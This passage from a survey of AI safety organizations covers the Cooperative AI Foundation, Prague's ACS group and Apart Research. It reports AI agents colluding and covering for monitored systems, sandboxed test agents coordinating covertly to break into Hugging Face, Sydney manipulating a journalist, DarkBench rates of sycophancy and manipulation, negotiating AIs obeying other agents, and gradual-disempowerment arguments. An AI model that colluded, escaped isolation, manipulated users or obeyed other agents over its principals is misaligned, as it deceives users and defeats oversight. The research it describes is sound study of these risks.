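| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or one compromised agent infects the others |

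Other researchers have adopted this scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI dangers that its editors update, has a category with the same three failures and seven factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven factors in its section on multi-agent risks. Adoption shows that the vocabulary is useful, but not how likely or serious the failures are.

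### Better cooperation, better cartels

The four abilities can also harm people outside the group that cooperates. Suppose the two assistants in the restaurant example set prices for the only two filling stations in a town. "Book one table" becomes "keep the price high", "book everywhere" becomes "undercut the other station", and the payoffs stay the same. If the assistants can't cooperate, they undercut each other and drivers get cheap fuel, but if they understand each other and can make believable promises, both keep prices high and drivers pay more.

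Hammond and colleagues describe something like this happening in Germany, where filling stations widely adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 and profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Such systems can learn by trial and error that high prices are profitable, without being programmed to collude. Collusion would also weaken some plans for making AI safe, because several of them use one AI system to check another and fail if the checker covers for the system it is checking.

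Threats are a separate problem. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can usually also bind itself to carry out a threat, and if it understands what others want, it also knows what they fear.

Dafoe and colleagues raised these problems in 2020 but hypothesized that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm. They gave three reasons. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as chess lessons for both players leave the balance between them unchanged. Over the history of life, larger cooperating groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones.

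The first reason is the weakest. A second-order effect can be larger than a first-order one, and a cartel usually costs buyers more than it earns the sellers, because some buyers pay the higher price and others go without. The second reason depends on everyone improving at about the same rate, which is doubtful if a few companies or states have much better AI than the rest. It also applies best to threats that only transfer wealth. For destructive threats, the paper relies on deterrence and gives nuclear weapons as its example, which many people would not find reassuring. On the third reason, the paper credits competition between groups with driving much of the growth in cooperation, so people have cooperated partly in order to defeat others.

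The foundation's answer is differential progress, which means supporting research that advances cooperative abilities faster than abilities that are equally useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. Dafoe and colleagues had suggested how to tell these abilities apart. Research on contracts should help cooperation more than research on one-sided commitments, because a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, while a one-sided commitment can serve as a threat. Messages that require no sacrifice from the sender are also fairly safe, because a listener who gains nothing from them can ignore them.

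This test works better against threats than against collusion, since a binding contract between the two filling stations is what a cartel would want. The foundation therefore also has to ask who is outside the agreement and what they lose from it. Some of its early grants are hard to classify. For example, it gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London to improve opponent shaping, a method by which an agent steers how other agents learn. The aim was to guide them toward results that are better for everyone, but an agent could use the same method to benefit only itself.

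More recent grants address the danger directly. Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University received 639,830 Swedish kronor, roughly $65,000, to work out how to measure AI systems' coercive abilities. Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study whether training data can give a model goals such as spite. One of the 2026 fellows is studying the circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and another is building a testbed with decoy agents that probe for collusion. These projects are small, and they began at least four years after the foundation did.

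The strongest point in the foundation's favor is that AI systems can collude even without research on cooperation. The German pricing algorithms appeared four years before the foundation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Holding back research on cooperation would not have prevented either case, but research on detecting collusion might have helped.

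### The foundation in 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation has treated the Hugging Face attack as a multi-agent failure and published a post on the attack's lessons in August 2026. By then, its concerns were attracting larger funders. In June 2026, it had announced a joint call for research on the safety of interacting agents, worth up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Google's charitable arm also supported the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the company's previous decade of work as focused on individual models.

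Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or up to $1 million for a larger project. The call covers testbeds, the behavior of agent networks, systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor large groups of agents. Its full text lists the 2025 risk report among three papers that inspired it. Applicants had to show that commercial interests were unlikely to solve their problem anyway. This addresses a fair worry about spending charitable money in this field, since the largest AI companies have their own reasons to make agents work together.

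The $10 million is a ceiling for the whole partnership, and the foundation's own share is not public. Schmidt Sciences manages the call. The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, and none were known by early October.

Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, reported that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the foundation's first chief executive in October, after two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Hadfield now chairs the board. The foundation counts as active because it posted regularly up to September 2026 and has planned a seminar for 5 November on how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another.

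## What does the Prague complex-systems group study, and how has it lasted?

The Cooperative AI Foundation mostly supports research on agents at the same level, such as two assistants competing for restaurant tables. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague also expects a future with many AI systems, but it focuses more on interactions between levels, such as those between a firm and its employees.

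Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak founded the group in 2022. Kulveit has a physics doctorate from Charles University and had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to his profile at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, he co-founded a project that modeled the Covid pandemic and advised several governments. Gavenčiak is a computer scientist who had worked at ETH Zurich and Google.

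### One interface at a time

The founders started from the idea of an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such interfaces exist between an AI company and its AI, between the company and its government, and between the government and its citizens, and each has its own alignment problem. Researchers usually work on one interface and set the others aside. They may plan, for example, to align the first very powerful AI with its makers and assume that it will then help to sort out politics. This works if the problems barely affect one another, but Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought there was a good chance that they interact strongly.

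Suppose a haulage company uses an AI system to plan its drivers' routes. The company, its staff, the AI and the regulator that limits driving hours can all want different things, so there are six interfaces, one between each pair. Engineers work on the interface between the company and the AI and succeed completely, so the AI plans exactly the routes the company wants.

Before the change, 40 people planned the routes, and the regulator heard about illegal schedules mainly when one of them reported it. If each planner has a 5% chance of reporting an illegal practice within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The company keeps only two planners to supervise the AI, so the chance falls to about 10%. The regulator has the same legal powers as before, but the company can now break the law with much less risk. A study of only the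 company and its AI would count this as a success because the AI obeys its owner.

How much this matters depends on where the regulator gets its information. If truck sensors send it the driving hours, losing 38 planners hardly affects enforcement, and the engineers were right to ignore the other interfaces. If the regulator instead orders the AI to report violations, the AI must serve two parties with opposed interests, and the company has a reason to weaken the reporting.

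The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this framing in a comment on the group's announcement. He thought the interface between developers and a single AI was far harder and more lethal than any other, and that nobody had a plan for it. He also thought diagrams that placed it beside politics encouraged people to work on easier problems that would not help.

The group replied that the two sides had different forecasts. It expected AI abilities to grow continuously, so that even the strongest system would be weaker than the rest of the world combined, and it expected companies and governments to be running partly on AI by the time the most dangerous systems arrived. Another commenter fairly objected that this combined assumptions that could be true or false separately, such as slow progress and the existence of AI too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to help with alignment. Yudkowsky's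 position also relies on a forecast, though, because if several systems of similar strength share the world, aligning one of them with its makers leaves most of the interfaces unchanged.

### Agents made of agents

The group's most ambitious project concerns hierarchical agency, in which agents consist of other agents. In May 2024, Kulveit told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that he calls something an agent if describing it in terms of what it wants gives a short and accurate account of what it does, an idea he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a list of the cat's muscle movements. By this test, companies, states and social movements can be agents, as can their members. Kulveit also thinks of a single person as made up of parts with different desires.

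Game theory describes agents on the same level well, including their threats, promises and the other skills that the Cooperative AI Foundation calls cooperative intelligence. Kulveit believes that nothing comparable exists for relations between a whole and its parts. He uses a cult as his example. A new member might value her career at 8 and the cult's growth at 2, then after a year of meetings value them at 1 and 9 and give up her job to recruit others. By her present values she has chosen well, and her goals match the cult's almost perfectly. A theory that takes each player's preferences as given misses the harm, which happened when the cult changed her preferences.

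Existing theories cover parts of this. Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences, for instance by voting, but it has no easy way to express a company's wish for more loyal employees. It also produces a decision or a contract, whereas Kulveit wants the whole to be the same kind of thing as its parts, so that the same mathematics applies one level up. Markets influence their traders, but in the standard models traders can only buy and sell, and the results change if they can also make deals outside the market. Cartesian frames, a method from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, don't include goals.

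A reader of the 2022 announcement pointed out that economists who study organizations have many models of the relationship between a firm and its employees. That literature would probably have been useful to the group, although much of it is about how to pay workers whose preferences are assumed to be fixed, so it doesn't cover cults, which change what their members want.

The same gap affects a single person with a single AI. The announcement included a simple model of a person as several parts with different wants, combined by a rule such as voting. An AI could align itself with the combined result, with whichever part is speaking, or with what the parts would agree on after reflection, and these can lead to very different behavior. The AI might also push a divided person to become more consistent, and so easier to serve, which the founders thought could be dangerous.

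Kulveit illustrated the point with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which told a *New York Times* journalist in early 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Most people saw this as plain misalignment. Kulveit did not dispute that but noted that the journalist wanted a good story and got one, while Microsoft wanted an engaging chatbot that did not embarrass it. When instructions conflict and nothing specifies which should prevail, almost any behavior is aligned with somebody's wishes.

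### Acting to make a prediction come true

Kulveit hopes to build the missing theory on mathematics close to active inference, which comes from neuroscience, particularly the work of Karl Friston. According to active inference, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and passes mainly the prediction errors back up through its layers. It can reduce an error by changing its prediction, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. If you predict that you will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, your brain works out the most likely positions of your muscles given that future, and your hand moves to match.

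A system that only avoided surprise would look for a dull, predictable environment. Active inference deals with this through "fixed priors", predictions that evolution set and experience cannot revise. Suppose your brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C but your senses report 36°C. In a simplified version of the mathematics, your brain settles on the belief that minimizes the error, which is the sum of the squared distances to the two values, each multiplied by a weight for how firmly your brain holds to that value. If the senses have a weight of 1 and the prediction has a weight of 0.1, the best belief is about 36.1°C and the remaining error is only 0.09, so you can accept the cold. If the prediction has a weight of 9, the best belief is 36.9°C and the error is 0.9, ten times as large. You can only remove that error by raising your temperature, for example by putting on a sweater.

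Filan doubted that one account could cover both perceiving and acting, since someone who predicts seeing a cup could satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of one. Kulveit said neuroscientists mostly accept that the brain predicts its inputs but disagree about whether the same machinery guides action. He compared the state of the theory's mathematics to that of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and thought attempts to explain all living things with the theory might be too bold.

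The group did get one result from the comparison, the December 2023 paper *Predictive Minds*, which treats language models as unusual active inference systems. The models learn by predicting text, and their output affects the world when people act on it or post it online. But they lack the fast feedback a person gets from moving a hand and immediately seeing the result. Kulveit thinks the idea of language models as simulators, which Conjecture had promoted, is largely a rediscovery of concepts that already existed in active inference under other names.

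Active inference appeals to the group because it allows several competing models inside one mind and already has a layered structure, which makes it a plausible starting point for describing agents within agents. In 2024, Kulveit called a full theory of such agents "a bit of a moonshot" and did not claim to have one.

### Losing control without a rebellion

The group's best-known work applies these ideas to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to seize power. Its six authors included Nora Ammann of ACS, the machine-learning researchers David Krueger and David Duvenaud, and Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments.

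*Gradual Disempowerment* uses "alignment" for societies as well as machines, meaning the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. Today's economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned in this sense, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labor and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for work about 60%, so most economic activity is people producing things for other people. Kulveit summarizes the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* by saying that civilization serves humans mostly because humans are extremely useful to it.

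If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, this usefulness disappears. Firms that insist on human decisions lose customers to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states, so the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it.

The mechanism is clearest in the case of states. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and it would also need fewer human police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. When Kulveit made the comparison with oil, Filan mentioned Norway and Australia, which are both resource-rich democracies. Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent institutions before the money arrived. This is reasonable, but it also gives some hope for today's democracies, which would have their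 institutions in place before most of the AI revenue came in.

Culture has had a different safeguard: ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to disappear, because communities that adopted them failed. According to the paper, AI systems could keep such ideas going without human believers. It gives Sydney as an early and fairly harmless example of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behavior in another company's model.

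The three systems could correct each other, but the paper argues that such corrections often move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then depend on a state that no longer needs them.

In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people may be richer than ever. For example, people might start out directing 90% of the world's wealth and AI systems 10%, with the wealth people direct growing by 5% a year and the wealth AI systems direct growing by 10%. After 50 years, people would have more than eleven times as much wealth as at the start but direct only 47% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't meet their basic needs.

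Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI systems may decide or own, and strengthening democratic processes. They expect the limits to work only temporarily, because the more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A sympathetic commentary, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, does not identify a good solution either.

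### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people would still own the machines. Owners could let AIs invest freely for them, so their wealth need not grow more slowly than anyone else's. The two growth rates in the example above would then be equal, and people would keep their 90%. Because only a small fraction of people own much capital, the likely result would be extreme concentration of power. The reply doubts that competition would ruin the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, since truthful AI advisers would warn them. It guesses that everyone losing power even though technical alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

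Kulveit responded that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its leader. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally, the president would be a dictator, and both the state and its citizens would resist that. If it served the state as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. This is an example of hierarchical agency, in which the state is an agent that could keep acting after all its members had lost their influence over it.

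Another commenter thought the comparison with kings weakened Kulveit's argument. English and French kings lost their power through civil war, revolution and execution, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. A co-author offered a different reason leaders might give in. Some would accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a century before their AI took over, and each person who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

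The critic has the stronger case on whether literally everyone would lose power, because the paper gives few concrete examples of how the people at the top would come to harm. But it does explain how nearly everyone else could lose influence, and the critic agreed that this would be a distinct route to concentrated power, since no small group would need to plot for it. The critic also found one version of the full scenario more convincing than expected, in which around twenty companies sell AI that doesn't seek power but serves people's interests imperfectly, and customers come to prefer the systems that play down the risks.

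The reply also suggests postponing work on the problem, because a slow process leaves time to study it and powerful AI could help. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version, *Gradual Disempowerment*, also doubted total disempowerment but conceded that some safeguards, such as AI systems that don't lie to their makers, would be hard to recover once lost, which weakens the case for waiting.

Later papers dispute what kind of problem this is. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) accepts that people may slowly lose control, but attributes this to their losing skills such as critical thinking and decision-making once AI does these things better, and denies that it is an alignment problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, which would make handing over decisions less alarming in itself. *Who's in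 Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents acting alone. If so, some effects should be measurable well before AI fully replaces anyone.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. The argument does depend on this assumption, because if progress stopped while companies and states still needed people for much of their work, people would keep much of the bargaining power that they lose in these scenarios.

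### A small group in a university

In 2024, Kulveit said that the group was dividing most of its time between theory about agents with limited ability to reason and experiments in which language models negotiated with each other or combined their preferences. One setup was a car sale in which one AI acts for the buyer and another for the seller. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to follow instructions, so the buyer's AI might obey when the seller's AI says that this is an amazing deal and it must buy. The group wanted to know how such results change as models become more capable, and wrote software called InterLab to run many of these tests.

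This kind of research suits a small academic group because it requires only paid access to existing models, whereas much research on a model's inner workings requires the model itself. Kulveit wanted dozens of groups to take it up, and his own group was collaborating with the Cooperative AI Foundation.

ACS belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute whose members include physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. A nonprofit also supports the group, which lets it pay competitive salaries and act more flexibly than a university department could. The founders wanted access to academic knowledge and thought academic critics would keep their standards high. Being at a university also let them supervise master's and doctoral students, so people who wanted an academic career could work on alignment without damaging it.

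The setting also had drawbacks. The founders described parts of academic culture and its incentives as dysfunctional, doctoral students had to complete the university's course requirements, and anyone who joined had to be willing to live in Prague. One researcher with similar interests commented on the announcement that he was not willing to move there. The group's size has limited it more. Kulveit said in 2024 that it had far more interesting questions than capacity and was "slightly overstretched".

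The group said at its launch that it was fully funded, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors, but gave no amounts. It therefore did not have to sell anything or look for investors at first, which helps explain why it could spend years on a theory that might never work. Conjecture, by contrast, dropped its first agenda within about a year.

ACS never grew much. It started with two founders and two collaborators, and in 2024 Kulveit named four colleagues: Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Ammann. An undated Charles University page about the research theme, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, lists Kulveit, the same four colleagues and Marek Hudík.

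The latest dated evidence of the group's own work is from early 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared and Kulveit contributed to the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks. ACS was still pursuing its founding aim then. Researchers were still debating its disempowerment argument in August 2026, but the state of the group in October 2026 is unclear.

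## Can weekend hackathons produce alignment researchers?

The Prague group has stayed small and works in one city. Apart Research, which started in the same year, planned to let anyone in the world try AI safety research for a weekend, then help people continue if their work looked promising.

Esben Kran, who founded Apart Research in Denmark in 2022, had a background in cognitive science, brain-computer interfaces and data science. One of his first projects, AI Safety Ideas, was a website that collected research questions. In November 2022, Apart began running hackathons called Alignment Jams. Hackathon teams usually write software quickly, but Apart's produce a short research report. In a 2023 funding application, Apart reported 13 hackathons, more than 900 participants and 168 projects, with local groups hosting events in over 30 places.

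Apart argued for hackathons on the grounds that alignment has too few researchers and that trying the work usually requires too much commitment. An engineer or physicist with a job normally has to win a place on a fellowship, and perhaps move to another city, before finding out whether the research suits them, whereas a hackathon takes only a weekend. It also lets Apart select people on what they produce, which helps those without a prestigious university on their CV.

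### From a weekend to a paper

Each event, which Apart now calls a sprint, has a theme, often chosen with a partner organization. Participants form teams and work for about 48 hours, online or at a local site, with talks and mentors to help newcomers. Judges then score the reports. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for an April 2026 event at which more than 40 judges would assess novelty, impact, rigor and clarity. Prizes totaled $6,000, and the top teams could expect an invitation to a fellowship.

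Hackathon entries are hard to judge consistently. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes a September 2026 sprint that Apart ran with the French AI safety center CeSIA. It drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, and Apart told judges to allow 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. At that rate, one judge would need nearly 100 hours to read every entry. Schipper read seven of his eight reports in one evening, and a script he used to check his scoring showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. A team's chance of advancing can therefore depend partly on when a judge reads its report.

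Promising teams enter the Studio, a stage that Apart added in late 2024, and spend four to six weeks turning the weekend's report into a research proposal. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes feedback sessions with staff and a short weekly progress form. Apart invites the teams with the most suitable proposals to its fellowship, which lasts four to six months. Fellows work remotely and part-time on a paper, with a project manager, research advice and computing resources. They can then use the paper to apply for jobs or doctoral places. Alex Foote, a data scientist, was lead author of a 2023 paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that grew out of an early hackathon project.

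Partner organizations have also used the hackathons for their own work. METR used one to collect tasks for testing AI systems and to look for people to hire. The Cooperative AI Foundation used one to gather material for its report on multi-agent risks. That event had more than 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions. Two of the submissions became workshop papers, and two contributed to the report.

An open event can also attract dangerous ideas. Apart said in 2023 that it removed unsafe projects from its site and had dealt with two major cases. For the biosecurity sprint, the organizers rejected any track in which teams would directly stress-test biosafety measures, and planned to review reports before releasing them.

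### DarkBench

Apart's best-known paper, *DarkBench* by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), grew out of these sprints. *DarkBench* tests chatbots for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into acting against their own intentions, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel.

They wrote example prompts by hand for six kinds of behavior, had language models generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results, which left them with 660 prompts. They gave these to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, all now old. Three of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged whether each of the 9,240 answers, including their own, showed each behavior.

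| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Tries to become the user's friend | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Writes harmful material on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presents itself as having human traits | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favors its own developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to agree with the user | 13% |

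The average rate across the six was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that a developer's choices affect the rate.

The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviors, so the 48% does not describe ordinary conversations. In one prompt, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend. A warm answer may count as user retention, although many people would call it kind. Harmful generation is an odd item on the list, because a chatbot that writes a persuasive essay in favor of extreme fasting is doing what its user asked, not manipulating that user.

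The judging was also uneven. Three people labeled 1,680 examples, and the researchers measured how well the model judges agreed with them using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Overall, the three model judges scored between 0.70 and 0.75, which is fairly good. They scored at least 0.90 for harmful generation but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking, which was the most common pattern in the results and among those they detected least reliably. The Gemini judge was also more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models.

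Kran and colleagues went further than their data when they wrote that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". A model might praise its maker because it was trained on text praising it, and answers alone can't show what the designers intended. Still, the benchmark let other researchers measure something that people had mostly discussed through anecdotes. ICLR chose the paper for one of its few oral presentations in 2025. Apart says the EU AI Office, which oversees the European Union's AI law, then invited Kran to advise on tests for manipulation.

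DarkBench shows that a sprint idea can lead to a respected paper. It is weaker evidence that sprints turn newcomers into researchers, because its first author was Apart's founder. Sami Jawhar, who contributed equally to the paper, is a better example, since Apart says he joined METR's technical staff largely because of a hackathon project.

### Counting people through the funnel

In a November 2025 fundraising post, Apart Research described its program as a funnel "with a wide entry and a narrow exit" and gave totals for its first three years.

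| Stage | Apart's count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathon participants | Over 5,000 | |
| Research reports | 485 | About one per 10 participants |
| Fellows | 105 | About one in 48 participants |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | About one per five fellows |
| Job placements | 30 | About one in 167 participants |

Another 45 people had been through the Studio since December 2024. These are Apart's own figures, and no outside audit of them is known. It is unclear whether "participants" includes people who signed up but submitted nothing, or counts repeat attendees more than once. The placements include jobs at METR and AI companies, but Apart did not say in the post how long people stayed in them.

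The same post gives average costs of about $12,500 for a hackathon, $1,000 for a Studio place and $5,000 for a fellowship. For the 45 hackathons Apart had run, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships, the total is about $1.13 million, or roughly $38,000 for each placement. That is cheap compared with a doctorate if Apart's program caused all 30 placements. If only ten of the 30 people entered the field because of it, the cost per additional researcher is about $113,000.

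Apart's main direct evidence that its hackathons lead people into AI safety comes from surveys. Participants in the early hackathons put their chance of working in the field 9.15 percentage points higher after the event than before. If that were accurate and held for all 5,000 participants, the hackathons would eventually produce about 458 additional careers. Apart knew of 30 placements, and some of those people would have entered the field anyway. Part of the gap could be careers that nobody recorded or that have yet to start, but people probably also overestimate how much an exciting weekend will change their lives. In another survey, Apart found that 80% of participants rated the event as worth at least twice what they would otherwise have done with the time. Donors can take that as evidence that people enjoyed the event and felt they learned from it.

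Career records would be better evidence, but Apart has few. When Yashvardhan Sharma, who supported the 2023 application, suggested following participants' careers, Kran replied that Apart hadn't had the capacity to track everyone and that its data were "not comprehensive". Apart was still working on tracking careers in November 2025. Organizers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had told it of several career changes that weren't in its records, so the figure of 30 may be too low.

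### Adding researchers or finding them

People who give up a weekend to write about AI safety are already interested in it, and many would probably have found another way into the field. The funnel then keeps only those who did best, able and motivated people who might have done well without Apart. In its 2025 appeal to donors, Apart Research described one participant, who judging by the details must be Jawhar, as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. Someone like that has plenty of other routes into a research job.

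There is some evidence on the other side. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, by a volunteer organizer, describes a 2026 sprint in Colombia where 179 people applied, 33 came and 25 submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research, and only two of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had published in the field. Teams at the Bogotá site won four of the 13 prizes and honorable mentions in a contest with 216 entries across 17 cities. Few fellowships or research offices operate in Colombia, so participants had fewer other ways to start than people in London or San Francisco. However, the organizer thought that most of a weekend's impact comes from what happens afterward, and was trying to keep the group going at night and on weekends around a full-time job.

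A hackathon can be useful even if everyone it finds would have become an alignment researcher anyway. A hackathon report shows an employer how someone works, which a CV does not, and a person who would have entered the field in 2027 may enter in 2025 instead. Luke Marks, a former fellow who went on to a research fellowship at Anthropic, estimated that the program saved him one and a half to two years. If powerful AI is close, two extra years of research matter a great deal. But counting job placements can overstate the gain, because METR would presumably have hired another candidate if Jawhar had not applied. The field then gains only the difference between what the two would contribute in that job, plus whatever the other candidate does instead.

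Separating these effects requires a comparison group of people who are as able and as interested as Apart's fellows but did not take part. People who never signed up are less interested, and people whom Apart turned down did worse in the judging. A lottery would avoid both problems. Suppose the judges find 200 candidates equally promising and Apart picks 100 of them at random for the fellowship. Three years later, it surveys all 200 and finds that 30 of the fellows and 22 of the others work in AI safety. The fellowship has added eight researchers, at a cost of $62,500 each if Apart spends $5,000 per fellow.

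Even this result would leave some doubt, because a gap of eight between two groups of 100 can easily arise by chance. Apart would need nearly 500 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, but it had 105 fellows in its first three years. An easier method is to compare teams that fell just above and just below the line for the Studio. Because judging is inconsistent, some of these teams will differ mainly in which judge they got, and when. The weekends are harder to test than the fellowship because anyone can join online.

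Another doubt is about the quality of the research. Renan Araujo, who supported the 2023 application, had run a hackathon with Apart for about 30 people through a program for Brazilian students. One former student became involved again and used the project to win a place on another fellowship. Araujo was enthusiastic about the search for talent but less sure of the research, and wondered whether Apart put too much effort into publishing it. Kran thought a conference deadline was an underrated way to train researchers, because they have to finish a paper and hear what reviewers think. Peer review catches some bad papers, but it doesn't establish whether a paper is useful.

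### The money and the 2025 appeal

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, totaling $130,050, for four hackathons on AI alignment, or about $32,500 per event. The grants date from December 2022, a month after the first Alignment Jam. Kran's other backers, according to Apart Research's biography *Esben Kran*, include the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects.

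Apart then grew quickly. In its application for the first half of 2024, it estimated that keeping its existing programs going would cost $164,000, or about $27,000 a month. By the spring of 2025, it was asking for $954,800 to run for a year, or about $79,600 a month. Nearly three quarters of that was for the equivalent of eight full-time staff. The new budget was about 40% more than the roughly $680,000 Apart had raised in the previous 12 months.

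Apart's existing money would run out in June 2025. It appealed for funding on Manifund, warning that without enough it would have to "disband a high-functioning team". In response, someone who had taken part in a hackathon and given about $300 posted a question on the EA Forum, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The questioner calculated that $500,000 would last six months. This is close to Apart's own figures of $238,700 for three months and $477,400 to reach the end of the year, or about $79,600 a month. The questioner also asked why an organization with that many staff had no reserve.

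In a long reply, Apart said it had been confident of getting a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned it down because the fund was short of money, a problem for many groups that year. Apart had also planned its growth on the assumption that its income trend from 2022 to 2024 would continue, but it did not in 2025. It thought it should have stayed at its mid-2024 size for longer and spent more time meeting funders in San Francisco and London. Donors were fairly willing to pay for specific research projects, but only three main funders would pay for general field-building.

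When another reader suggested that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support, Apart denied it. Apart said that Open Philanthropy had made "a few smaller grants" that were pivotal but had always provided a minority of its funding, and that it was hard to understand why the funder had not supported the group's growth. Open Philanthropy's reasons are not public. Apart had little evidence about careers, so a grantmaker who liked the hackathons could still reasonably have doubted that tripling the budget would triple the benefit.

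The campaign ended on 13 July 2025 with $619,921, about 65% of its target, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* (2026), which took the figure from Apart's donation page. At the planned budget, that would have lasted just under eight months. By November, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number in the appeal. If payroll also halved and other costs stayed the same, Apart would spend about $609,000 a year, and the money would last just over 12 months. It is not known how many people Apart laid off and how many left for other reasons.

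### Apart in 2026

Apart's leadership changed around the same time. The 2025 appeal listed Kran as an adviser and Jaime Raldúa Veuthey as a research engineer. By that November, Apart was calling Kran its previous chief executive. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua* confirms that Raldúa Veuthey now has the job, though the institute's undated profile *Esben Kran* still calls Kran a co-director of Apart. Kran went on to co-found Seldon Labs with Finn Metz, who had advised Apart on operations and funding. Seldon planned to spend early 2026 in San Francisco helping five to ten startups that work on AI security and related tools, which would bring people into the field through investment instead of fellowships.

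Apart now does its own research as well as field-building. Apart Research's *About* describes a research division that studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI, the subject of DarkBench. Apart also offers fellowships with partners. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* invited people to work part-time on projects led by mentors, in a program with Atlas Computing. Those fellows join a topic that a mentor has chosen, whereas teams in the original fellowship developed their own hackathon ideas.

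Apart Research was active as of September and October 2026. After the September sprint, it scheduled two more. The *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), set for 6 to 8 November, is about failures that appear when many AI agents negotiate, trade and share tools. The *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), set for 11 to 13 December, asks teams to find ways to tell rogue AI agents from ones that a person is steering.

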